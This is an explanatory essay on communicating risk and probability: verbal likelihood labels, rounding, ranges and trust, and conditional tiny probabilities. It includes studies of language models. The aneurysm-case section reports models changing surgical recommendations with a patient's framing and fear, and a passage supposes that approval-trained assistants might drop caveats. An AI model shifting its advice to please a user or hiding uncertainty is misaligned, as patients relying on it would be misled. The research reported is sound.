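GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, compared with 0.78 for the next model, and it chose the same word every time it saw the same case. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, which was still the highest of the nine models. Every model relied on a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the exact chance and the amount of evidence behind it didn't help, so they seem to have had trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

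The 0.37 probably understates GPT-5.4's performance. The researchers ranked uncertainty by how much evidence each simulated prediction represented, but they gave the models only the estimates, whose spread also depends on the chance itself. With evidence equivalent to 150 cases, estimates vary by about 4 percentage points around a chance of 55% but by only 2 points around 5%. A model that judged certainty by the spread would therefore score lower for a sensible answer. When the researchers scored uncertainty by the spread, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

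The 0.96, however, may be too generous, because it measures whether the words are in the right order, not whether each word suits its number. In a separate comparison with expert definitions, GPT-5.4 was off by an average of only 8 percentage points. But the lowest chance in the test was 5%, and GPT-5.4 used all seven words, as a full score required, so it must have described a chance of around 5% as "exceptionally unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses the same seven terms, reserves that one for chances of 1% or less.

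A 5% chance is also 12,500 times the chance of the allergic reaction in the opening question, which is 4 in a million. The test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would describe 4 in a million sensibly, or distinguish it from 25 in a million. A seven-word list with one term for everything below 1% can't express that difference anyway.

### Words, numbers or both

The best argument for words is that they help readers interpret a probability. The chemical-plant experiments showed that people who see one tiny probability by itself often can't tell whether it is good or bad. With "very rare", they can tell immediately and without arithmetic, which matters for the many adults with low numeracy. Psychologists call this general meaning the gist. The English survey suggests that "rare" conveys it fairly well, since so few people thought a "rare" side effect was likely.

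A word such as "rare" also includes the writer's judgement of how much a chance matters, which the reader can't check. A 1 in 2,000 chance of a mild rash and a 1 in 2,000 chance of death are both "rare" on a label, although a patient might accept the first and refuse the second. Patients also can't use words to work out their total risk over ten years of tablets, or to compare two drugs in the same frequency band. Better vocabulary is unlikely to solve this. In one study cited by Büchter and colleagues, people put even "almost never" at 9.9%, and the researchers citing it suspect that there may be no suitable word for rare side effects.

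Patients mostly want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, 54% to 95% of people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. In the other two, a group of mothers asked about the care of newborn babies and the women treated for breast cancer, a slight majority preferred words. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, people who got numbers were also more satisfied and more willing to take the medicine. Greater willingness is a benefit only if the medicine is right for the patient, but these people also estimated the risk more accurately.

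In the six samples that offered words and numbers together, between 18% and 54% of people chose that option. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* reports two studies in which people expected more side effects when given words alone than when given words with numbers. But adding words to numbers may do some harm. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding the label's word to a numerical band raised the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. Readers probably still interpret "common" and "rare" partly by their everyday meanings, even when the correct figure is next to them.

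An assistant should therefore give the number first and treat a description in words as optional. If it adds one, an ordinary phrase such as "so it's very unlikely to happen to you" gives the gist without using a label term that has a technical meaning. None of these experiments tested that wording at 4 in a million, so this advice rests on results for much larger chances.

When a user asks what "rare" means, the assistant can give the official range and say when it applies: "On a European medicine leaflet, 'rare' means that between 1 and 10 people in every 10,000 get the side effect. If your doctor used the word, they may have meant something else, so you could ask them for a number." Even when the condition is serious, this is more useful than declining to give a figure. If the leaflet lists the frequency as "not known", the assistant should say that nobody has a reliable figure rather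 than supply its own.

Assistants also rewrite other people's writing. Ballon imagines a doctor who drafts a note calling a vaccine's serious side effects "unlikely", and an AI assistant that polishes it into a warning about "a meaningful risk". The doctor sends it without noticing the change, and the patient begins to hesitate. An assistant that edits, summarises or translates a message like this should keep the writer's probability word. It can also ask the doctor for the figure behind the word, since the doctor is more likely than the patient to have one.

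## How many digits should be given, and how should doubt be shown?

Suppose the doctor replies that "unlikely" meant 2.133%, the figure a risk calculator displayed. The assistant then has to decide how many of those digits the patient needs and whether to mention how far off the estimate could be.

A number's significant figures are the digits that carry information about its size, not the zeros that only hold a place. The calculator's 2.133% has four, and 0.0004% has one. Zeros at the end can be ambiguous. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein point out in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022) that 5,000 could be a count rounded to the nearest thousand, hundred or ten. Scientific notation removes the ambiguity, because 5 × 10³ has one significant figure and 5.0 × 10³ has two.

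False precision means giving more digits, or more certainty, than the evidence supports.

### How false precision arises

Copying a calculator's output can easily give an answer more digits than the data support. Dividing a $2 trillion deficit by 340 million people gives $5,882.35, but the deficit is an estimate with about two reliable figures, so "about $5,900" is as exact as the answer can be. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, describe a 55-year-old woman who checks her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites and gets 2.1% from one and 5.05399% from the other. The second figure has six digits, but the two differ so much that at least one must be wrong from the first digit on.

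Converting units can also add digits. A mile is 1.609344 kilometres, so an assistant might turn "about a million miles" into 1,609,344 km. According to *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, people usually take round numbers as approximate unless they come with a word such as "exactly". The converted figure is no longer round, so readers lose that sign that it is approximate, whereas "about 1.6 million km" keeps it. Nguyen and colleagues mention a team that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet and reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded.

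False precision is worst when an assistant gives a number for something nobody has measured. If a leaflet lists a side effect's frequency as "not known" and an assistant answers "about 0.03%", even the single digit is unjustified. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes a "congruence principle" that an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty allows. By this principle, speakers should seem less credible when they predict exactly what nobody can calculate, but readers don't always notice the false precision. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) cites earlier work in which census counts down to the last person led users to think the counts were more precise than they were.

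### What extra digits do to readers

Witteman and colleagues asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that calculates the risk of kidney cancer. Participants answered questions about their health and then saw a randomly assigned lifetime risk, either 2% or a nearby figure with up to three decimals, such as 2.133% or 1.867%. A second imaginary website gave them another version of the figure. After an unrelated survey of about ten minutes, the researchers asked them, without warning, to recall both figures.

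| Decimals shown | Recalled exactly | Recalled to within 50% | Perceived size (0 to 1) | Found it highly believable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 96% | 0.21 | 52% |
| One | 83% | 94% | 0.24 | 45% |
| Two | 70% | 95% | 0.23 | 45% |
| Three | 43% | 94% | 0.26 | 42% |

Exact recall fell with each added digit, but it is a harsh test for a figure like 2.133%, since hardly any patient needs the final digit. The second column gives a fairer test, and whole numbers did better there by only one or two percentage points. People also judged the risk to be larger with three decimals than with none, although their ratings dipped slightly at two. This held whether the decimals took the figure above or below 2%, so even 1.867% apparently felt larger than 2%. All these effects were small. Shortening the website's questionnaire raised perceived size by 0.03, about as much as adding one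 decimal did.

Rounding makes a bigger difference with large numbers. Nguyen and colleagues gave 1,047 people three news excerpts containing either exact numbers, such as 41,282, or those numbers rounded to one digit, such as 40,000. The researchers marked every answer against the exact figures, which put people who saw round numbers at a disadvantage. Even so, 68% of their answers were within 10% of the exact figure, compared with 49% for people who saw exact numbers. When people had to calculate with the numbers, such as working out what share of applicants a university had accepted, the gap widened, to 60% compared with 27%.

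Some mistakes were off by whole orders of magnitude, such as recalling 40,108 as 4,000 or 400,000. People who saw round numbers were half as likely to be off by 100% or more. However, the researchers had adjusted the numbers so that rounding never changed one by more than 10%. Rounding to one digit can change a number much more. For example, it turns 1.5 million into 2 million, which is a third too high. Rounding to two digits always keeps the error below 5%.

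In surveys by the same team, people generally wanted two or three digits when a word gave the scale, as in "58.4 million". When the options contained only digits, as in "58,400,000", they wanted more digits as the numbers grew. An assistant that writes "million" or "billion" can therefore round more without disappointing its readers.

### Do exact numbers seem more credible?

Studies of bargaining and advice suggest that precise numbers are more persuasive than round ones. *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others* reports that negotiators who name precise sums seem better informed and receive counteroffers closer to the amount they named. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* adds that people take precision as a sign of confidence and are more likely to follow a precise adviser.

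Health estimates only partly fit this pattern. In the kidney cancer experiment, people found whole numbers the most believable. When Witteman and colleagues showed people two versions side by side, most considered them equally believable and equally scientific, but those who saw a difference more often called the longer number more scientific. Exact figures can also make good news less impressive. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Consumers Prefer Round Numbers Even When the Specific Number Is Better News* (2020) applies Gaurav Jain's research to vaccines, where people are likely to think one described as 91.27% effective is less effective than one described as 90% effective.

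These results may differ because a negotiator's exact offer suggests some research, while a decimal in a personal risk mostly makes the risk harder to understand. A language model can produce four digits as easily as one, so users who take the extra digits as a sign of research, as bargainers may, will trust the figure for a bad reason.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

Rounding only hints at doubt, but scientists and journalists often avoid stating it openly because they expect to lose the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation in five experiments. In one, about 1,200 people read that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with the doubt expressed in different ways. The table compares five of the wordings with the plain figure.

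| Wording | Number seemed more uncertain | Trust in the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "an estimated 116,000" | No | No clear change |
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | Yes | No clear change |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | Yes | Lower |
| "116,000 (±99,000)" | Yes | Lower |
| 116,000, but it "could be somewhat higher or lower" | Yes | Lower |

None of the wordings changed trust in the civil servants who produced the figure. Combining four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range with a central estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a caveat without numbers lowered it by 0.55. In their trial with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website, adding "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not significantly affect trust.

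Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "(range between 10% and 34%)" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a caveat without numbers lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

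An assistant can therefore give a range without much risk to its reputation. But readers should trust a number somewhat less when it is uncertain, so if a range leaves their trust unchanged, they may not have noticed it. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, readers found a forecast of 591 deaths a day no less certain when "(range between 371 and 1081)" followed it. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. Readers may learn from a range that a number is uncertain without grasping how uncertain it is.

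Average effects can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) told 600 Americans either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not, with or without a caveat. The caveat lowered trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and raised trust among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted. A second study, on extreme weather, found the same pattern. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such split in responses to immigration figures, perhaps because their messages were less controversial. An assistant that learned from users' approval might learn to omit caveats for people who already agree with the evidence.

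van der Bles and colleagues also cite research in which people's views on climate change and gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought likely. A central estimate leaves less room for this, and so does the word "around". *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) argues that "around 20" conveys that values near 20 are likelier than distant ones. But "around" and "estimated" did not make readers see a number as uncertain in these experiments, so an assistant that wants to warn the user should give the range as well.

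A range doesn't seem to make a risk harder to remember. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* describes a trial in which women recalled their breast cancer risk equally well whether it was given as a single figure, a range or both. But people can remember a figure without believing it. In another study the paper covers, 71% of the 102 people who correctly recalled their estimate thought their true risk was higher.

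Explaining where the doubt comes from probably helps. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* warns that ranges alone can increase worry and reduce understanding, and that unwarranted certainty can do damage later, when people meet conflicting information. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, advise communicators to work out which type of uncertainty they face. "Only one small study has measured this" is a different claim from "experts disagree about this", and an assistant shouldn't describe a lack of data as a dispute, because *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that sources are less credible when experts appear to be in conflict than when they agree that the answer is uncertain.

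### When a tiny risk could be ten times larger

In these experiments, the top of the range was mostly two or three times the bottom. Estimates of very rare events can be far less certain, because they are often based on only a few cases. Suppose the 1-in-250,000 chance of an allergic reaction came from a study that counted reactions. The table shows how the uncertainty depends on the size of the study. It uses the standard 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such studies.

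| Reactions | Patients | Best estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250,000 | 4 in a million | 0.1 to 22 in a million |
| 4 | 1 million | 4 in a million | 1 to 10 in a million |
| 40 | 10 million | 4 in a million | 2.9 to 5.4 in a million |

All three studies give the same estimate, but the upper end of the smallest study's interval is more than 100 times the lower end. If a study of 3,000 patients found no reactions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The intervals are valid only if doctors reported every case. If they reported only one case in ten, the true rate would be about 40 in a million, which is outside all three intervals.

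The best estimate matters even more when the range is this wide. A reader given only "0.1 to 22 in a million" might settle on the middle, about 11, which is nearly three times the best estimate of 4. Since readers hardly respond to a range's width, the assistant could also put the doubt in words: "The best estimate is 4 in a million, but it's based on a single case. The true rate could be about five times higher, or much lower." No experiment has tested this wording.

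### One in a billion, if the argument is right

Some tiny probabilities come from a chain of reasoning, with no cases to count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of the event if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the event and *A* the argument being sound. The overall chance is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

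Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The result depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed, which the argument itself cannot settle:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 in a billion |
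| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 100 |

Nobody can rely on "1 in a billion" without a separate reason to think the catastrophe very unlikely even if the argument fails. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes more to the total risk than the argument's own figure does if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw exceeds about 1 in 10 million. The total risk would reach 1% only if every flaw meant disaster, and most bad arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway.

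A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and only obvious failures lead to retraction. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. A flaw does not necessarily mean danger, however, and in this case the corrected argument put the risk even lower, at under 1 in a trillion per year.

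*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that, so the exponent conveys almost nothing about the real risk.

One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean the true chance is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that there is hardly any room below 1 in a billion, so almost any correction raises the average. Another objection is that this reasoning would make people afraid to drop a pencil, since no proof that doing so is safe is perfect. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The adjustment matters only when the stakes are enormous, so an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves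 attention, but the same chance of a house fire does not.

Estimates of small probabilities can be reliable, too. A lottery in which players choose six numbers from 59 has 45,057,474 combinations, so a ticket's chance of winning the jackpot is about 1 in 45 million. This estimate is reliable because the calculation is short and can be checked against past draws. Support from a second, independent argument also makes an estimate more reliable. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Having a model check its own answer helps less, because it may repeat the same mistake.

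The formula also applies to the assistant's own errors. Suppose it quotes a drug's reaction rate from memory as 4 in a million, but 1 time in 100 it has confused the drug with another whose rate is 1 in 1,000. Someone who knew this should estimate the chance of a reaction at about 14 in a million, mostly because of the possible mix-up. The assistant should look the figure up and name the source, or say that it is working from memory. It shouldn't quote 14 in a million, because that is neither drug's rate.

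*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that researchers know little about how to convey uncertainty that is hard to quantify. An assistant could write, "The calculation gives 1 in a billion, but that figure holds only if its assumptions are right. Nobody can be that sure of them, so I'd take it as 'extremely unlikely' and not as an exact figure."

### Rounding without losing the difference

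Two significant figures are enough for most explanations, and one is often enough. The assistant should keep all the digits while it calculates and round once at the end. Rounding the two drugs' risks first, from 25 and 4 in a million to 30 and 4, would change the difference from 21 to 26. A dose or a tax bill needs every digit, because the user will act on the exact amount.

The main objection to rounding is that it can erase a difference that matters. Chances of 0.4% and 0.04% both become "under 1%", although the first is ten times the second. "Under 1%" may also mislead by suggesting that a risk is too small to matter, even when the outcome is death. Teigen reports that one-sided limits suggest a direction, so that "less than 200" people, for example, implies a disappointing turnout.

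This problem comes from rounding to a fixed decimal place. Witteman and colleagues recommend whole percentages, but they tested risks near 2%, which is 5,000 times the chance of the allergic reaction. Their rule would round every risk below 0.5% to zero. Rounding to significant figures avoids this, since even rounding to one leaves 0.4% (40 in 10,000) and 0.04% (4 in 10,000) unchanged.

Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Risks of 1.4% and 1.6% become 1% and 2%, so one treatment seems twice as dangerous as the other. Witteman and colleagues accept one decimal place when it is needed to show a difference, and writing the risks as 14 and 16 in 1,000 avoids decimals. The assistant should also check whether the evidence supports the comparison. If each figure came from a study of 1,000 patients, a difference of two patients could easily be due to chance, and the assistant should say that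 the studies found no clear difference.

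## If every format changes how big a number feels, which is faithful?

After rounding a risk, an assistant still has to choose a format, and each format gives a slightly different impression of size. The experiments on percentages and 1-in-X figures measured how much these impressions differ, but couldn't show which one is right, because a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk" has no correct position for 1%.

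Even identical words can give different impressions. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues showed each person five risks in a single format. Two of the groups saw the 1% risk as "1 in 100", one among other 1-in-X figures and the other among counts out of 100. The first group rated it around 20 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, but the difference disappeared among people who saw the 1% risk first. An assistant therefore needs some standard for judging the impression it gives, because it can't avoid the problem by finding a neutral format.

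### Four possible standards

The simplest standard is literal accuracy, which requires that the figures are correct and the reader can repeat them. Anyone can check this without deciding how worried the reader should be, but misleading explanations can easily meet the standard. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% but carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative and the second absolute. If the risk of a heart attack was 0.4% to begin with, the drug prevents exactly as many heart attacks as it causes liver injuries. Readers can also remember a figure without understanding it. *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information* reports that people looked at their risk figures and remembered some of them, but relied on them little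 when making sense of their risk.

According to the psychologist Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people store information in two forms at once, the exact words and numbers (verbatim) and the bottom-line meaning (gist), and mostly use the gist to make decisions. For *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* (2025), Reyna, Edelson and colleagues surveyed 722 students and 185 other adults about the flu vaccine. On average, both groups rated its overall risks as about "low", yet put the chance of specific harms at 16% and 18%. Among the other adults, these percentages did not significantly predict who planned to get vaccinated once the researchers accounted for the simple ratings and other answers. The survey can't establish that the gist caused people's decisions, but it suggests that an explanation should be judged by the gist people take from it.

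But someone has to choose the correct gist. For the flu vaccine, Reyna and colleagues favour "essentially no risk, high benefits". Many people instead think that they feel fine now and that a vaccination might make them feel ill, which the researchers regard as a failure to understand prevention. However, *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening* leaflet describes gist as subjective and dependent on a person's values, emotional state and skills, so two well-informed people may reach different ones. A chosen gist can also make a risk sound too small. According to *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, the designers of an Australian medicine leaflet wanted readers to conclude that most people would not have side effects, which would be true even if 40% of patients did.

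It's also possible to judge impressions only by how they relate to one another. Freeman and colleagues used criteria that Neil Weinstein and Peter Sandman proposed in 1993, including that people should see a greater risk as greater, and that people facing the same risk should respond to it similarly. A stricter version would also preserve ratios. If *f*(*p*) is how large a chance *p* seems, then for any two chances

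*f*(*p*) / *f*(*q*) = *p* / *q*,

which is true only if *f*(*p*) = *kp* for some constant *k*. The constant can have any positive value, so nobody has to decide how large one risk should feel on its own.

Researchers can test this standard directly. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people rated chances of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons, but equivalently when they saw frequencies. Exact ratios are unrealistic at the extremes, though. Someone who puts 20% at 60 on a 100-point slider would have to put 4 in a million at 0.0012. At most, an assistant can hope that users get the order of magnitude roughly right. Correct ratios can also mislead when the reader has too few risks to compare. The 1995 warning about the contraceptive pill gave the right ratio but left out the higher risk of clots from pregnancy.

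Finally, an explanation might count as faithful if it helps readers make a decision they would still endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. This standard gives a reason to prefer one impression to another. If a patient refuses a drug they need because "1 in 250,000" sounded frightening, and later regrets it, the correct figure didn't help them decide well. But an assistant can't observe what a user would endorse, and could easily mistake its own view of sensible behaviour for the user's. Taken alone, the standard would even permit lying, because telling a nervous patient that severe reactions never happen might well lead to the decision the patient would endorse.

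### Four ways to describe one side effect

The table applies these standards to the allergic reaction, which affects 4 in every million people who take the drug. The alternative drug's risk is 25 in a million, or 1 in 40,000.

| Wording | Literally accurate? | Correct gist? | Order and ratios? | A decision the user would endorse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "1 in 250,000" | Yes | Unclear: some readers will think "it could be me" | No: "1 in 40,000" can look like the smaller risk | Unclear |
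| "There's essentially no risk" | No | Yes, for most users | No: it describes both drugs equally well | Usually, but not if the user then ignores a swollen throat |
| "4 in a million, compared with 25 in a million for the other drug" | Yes | Unclear: the other drug may sound dangerous | Yes | Only useful if the user can choose between them |
| "Very unlikely: about 4 in a million. Get emergency help if your throat swells" | Yes | Yes | Partly: it has no second risk to compare | Yes, for most users |

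The standards conflict most over "essentially no risk". *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, which sets out fuzzy-trace theory, explains that people see zero and non-zero outcomes as different in kind, as the absence of something and its presence. A reader may therefore take 1 in 250,000 to mean either "none" or "some". Reading it as "none" makes the two drugs look equally safe, while reading it as "some" could lead a patient to refuse the drug even if the untreated illness is far more dangerous.

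The standards can carry different weights. Literal accuracy should be the minimum, since without it users can't check or reuse what they hear. Order and rough ratios should come next, because researchers can test them without deciding what the reader ought to do. Considering the user's decision helps most in choosing what to include, such as the other drug's risk or the warning signs. The gist is a good final check, and if the user replies "so it never happens" or "so I could be next", the assistant should try again.

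### Giving two formats at once

If percentages make a risk seem smaller and counts make it seem larger, an assistant could give both. Freeman and colleagues suggest this "for balance", pairing a percentage with a count out of a large total such as 10,000. But they didn't compare the pair with either format alone, so it's unclear whether the two impressions average out. Readers might adopt the more alarming one, as people did when Viscusi gave them a high and a low estimate of the same danger. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* reports that describing outcomes as gains or losses still affects choices when each option is fully described, so giving people the full picture may not remove the influence of wording.

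A second format also makes the answer longer. "4 in a million (0.0004%)" is short enough, but comparing three side effects of two drugs would take twelve numbers instead of six. Freeman and colleagues warn that too many numbers can overwhelm readers, and one person they interviewed complained that a scale was "just all zeros everywhere!"

A comparison may reduce the effect of format more than a second format would. When people in one of the COVID-19 experiments saw only a number, they rated counts out of 1,000 as riskier than percentages at every level from 0.1% to 20%. When they also saw the typical risks for men of different ages, the difference was significant only for a 1% risk. But comparisons also strongly influence ratings. People who read descriptions that didn't match the number rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old with diabetes and a heart condition higher than a 20% risk for a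 healthy 30-year-old. An assistant should therefore add a relevant comparison before a second format, and check what the comparison suggests apart from the number.

### Informing or persuading

Some people who explain risks want to change what readers do as well as what they believe. In 2020, Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence, the first of which is to inform, not persuade. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise the other four: offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and pre-empt misinformation.

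Kerr and colleagues then tested the rules. In one experiment, unvaccinated UK adults read either a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service website, or a balanced rewrite. The two groups trusted their texts about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. In another experiment, on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced text more, but the persuasive text still won more support, so a message can sway people who trust it less. On both topics, readers who started out neutral or sceptical trusted the balanced text more.

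Public health, by contrast, has a tradition of trying to change behaviour. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* adopts a definition in which the purpose of health communication is to promote behaviours and policies that improve health. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) argues that health authorities may sometimes persuade, particularly when the evidence is strong, the danger is serious and the behaviour affects other people. The authorities should be open about their reasons, avoid distorting the evidence, and be confident that most well-informed people would agree. For measles vaccination, the benefits so clearly outweigh the harms that informing people and persuading them may differ little. For breast cancer screening, the balance is less clear for some women, so a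 campaign to raise attendance would be very different from a guide to help women decide.

Brown objects mainly to persuasion that looks like information, which Brown calls "sneaky". A leaflet in neutral, scientific language leads readers to expect a balanced account, so if it leaves out a drawback, they will assume there isn't one. A campaign that shames drunk drivers at least makes its aim obvious. Brown accepts that serious harm to third parties might justify persuasion, but doubts that a risk to the reader's own health would. An assistant's answers also look like information, so hidden persuasion in them would be sneaky in Brown's sense.

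Freeman and colleagues asked 2,500 UK adults in the summer of 2020 whether a national tool for estimating personal COVID-19 risk should inform people or persuade them, and 63% leaned towards persuasion. Of those, 61% wanted the tool to make others more cautious, which is about 38% of everyone surveyed and not the majority the researchers reported. The answer this group chose also mentioned that people at low risk could still spread the virus, and that kind of harm to others might justify persuasion. When the same team asked 500 people how they would want a doctor to describe their own risk, most preferred a precise number to a category such as "high" or "low".

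The best argument for persuasion is that it can prevent harm to other people. That argument applies when someone asks how risky it is to drive after several drinks, but not to the user with the new prescription, because an allergic reaction harms only the person who has it. Even with the driver, the assistant should give the real figures and openly advise against driving.

### Adapting to the user

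A wording that informs one person can mislead another. Trevena and colleagues report that people with low numeracy tend to overestimate risks, and that moods, labels and framing influence them more. They also cite a national survey in which a quarter of Americans couldn't say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters (2020), in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, report that people who are anxious about maths also tend to understand risks less well. Some users may therefore need a different explanation to form the same belief as everyone else.

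An assistant usually doesn't know how numerate a user is, and a guess based on their spelling or job could be wrong and insulting. It can instead give everyone a plain answer with one count and little arithmetic, then offer more detail, so numerate users lose very little.

Users may also say what they want. If someone asks for no numbers, the assistant can say "very unlikely" and offer the figure. If someone wants reassurance, it can give the reassuring facts first, provided it doesn't understate the risk or leave out a warning. A smoker who asks for help quitting has chosen the goal, so arguments for quitting aren't manipulative, but the figures still have to be correct.

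### Three models and 67 brain aneurysms

An assistant may change its advice as well as its tone when users are anxious. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst. Doctors can monitor an aneurysm, fill it with coils threaded through a blood vessel, or open the skull and clip it. A hospital's expert panel had recommended monitoring in 49 cases, coiling in 10 and clipping in 8.

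The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro four versions of each case, all with the same medical facts. They ran each version five times and took the most common recommendation. The table shows how many of the 67 cases each model recommended for clipping.

| Version of the case | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician's summary | 17 | 9 | 17 |
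| Patient, neutral | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Patient, afraid of treatment | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Patient, afraid of leaving it untreated | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The largest drop came when the patient rather than a clinician described the case, before the researchers added any anxiety. This change is hard to defend, since the patient's version contained no new facts or preferences. It moved 20 recommendations into line with the panel and 18 out of line.

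Anxiety had smaller effects. Claude gave no clear recommendation in 4 cases when the patient was neutral and in 13 when the patient feared treatment. Across the three models, the two anxious versions moved 18 recommendations away from the panel's choice and 10 towards it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In each comparison, between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same. Some of the shifts may have been reasonable, because fear of surgery can be a legitimate reason to choose something else. If so, the assistant should say that the patient's fear changed its advice.

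The models' style also depended on what the patient feared. Gemini opened with sympathy in 85% of its answers to patients afraid of leaving the aneurysm untreated, compared with 40% for those afraid of treatment. Unlike a switch from clipping to coiling, sympathy changes the explanation without changing the message. The study didn't examine how the models described the risks, but the same distinction applies there. An assistant can adapt the order, tone, format and level of detail to the user. The probability, its uncertainty, the available options and any essential warnings should stay the same unless the user supplies a relevant preference or fact, such as a previous allergic reaction to a drug rather than just a fear of one.

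For example, the assistant could tell a calm user, "About 4 in every million people who take this drug have a severe allergic reaction. Get emergency help if your face or throat swells or you have trouble breathing." It could tell a frightened user, "I can see why that worries you. It's very unlikely. About 4 in every million people who take this drug have a severe allergic reaction. If your face or throat swells or you have trouble breathing, get emergency help straight away, because doctors can treat it."

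## How well do assistants explain scale now, and how could it be tested?

The aneurysm study compared models' recommendations but didn't assess how well they explained a number. Only a few studies have examined the explanations themselves, and most of those check the text without asking readers what it meant to them.

### Percentages that disappear

Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, in *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, studied the kind of summary that doctors now ask ChatGPT to write for patients. For each of six procedures, from ultrasound to chemotherapy, they collected a patient article from Harvard Health and a research paper with more detailed evidence. They asked ChatGPT-4 to explain the risks to an average patient in easy language, and counted how many of 50 facts from the research papers appeared in the summaries.

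| Documents | Prompt | Facts carried over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article and paper | Explain the risks simply | 0 of 50 |
| Article and paper | The same, but naming both files and allowing details from the paper | 47 of 50 |

Thirty of the 50 facts were figures, and 27 of those came through with the longer prompt. GPT-5 gave nearly the same results.

ChatGPT left out percentages even when the paper that reported them was its only source. One paper reported weakness in 95% of chemotherapy patients and fatigue in 90%, but ChatGPT wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak", which a reader could take to mean a 10% chance.

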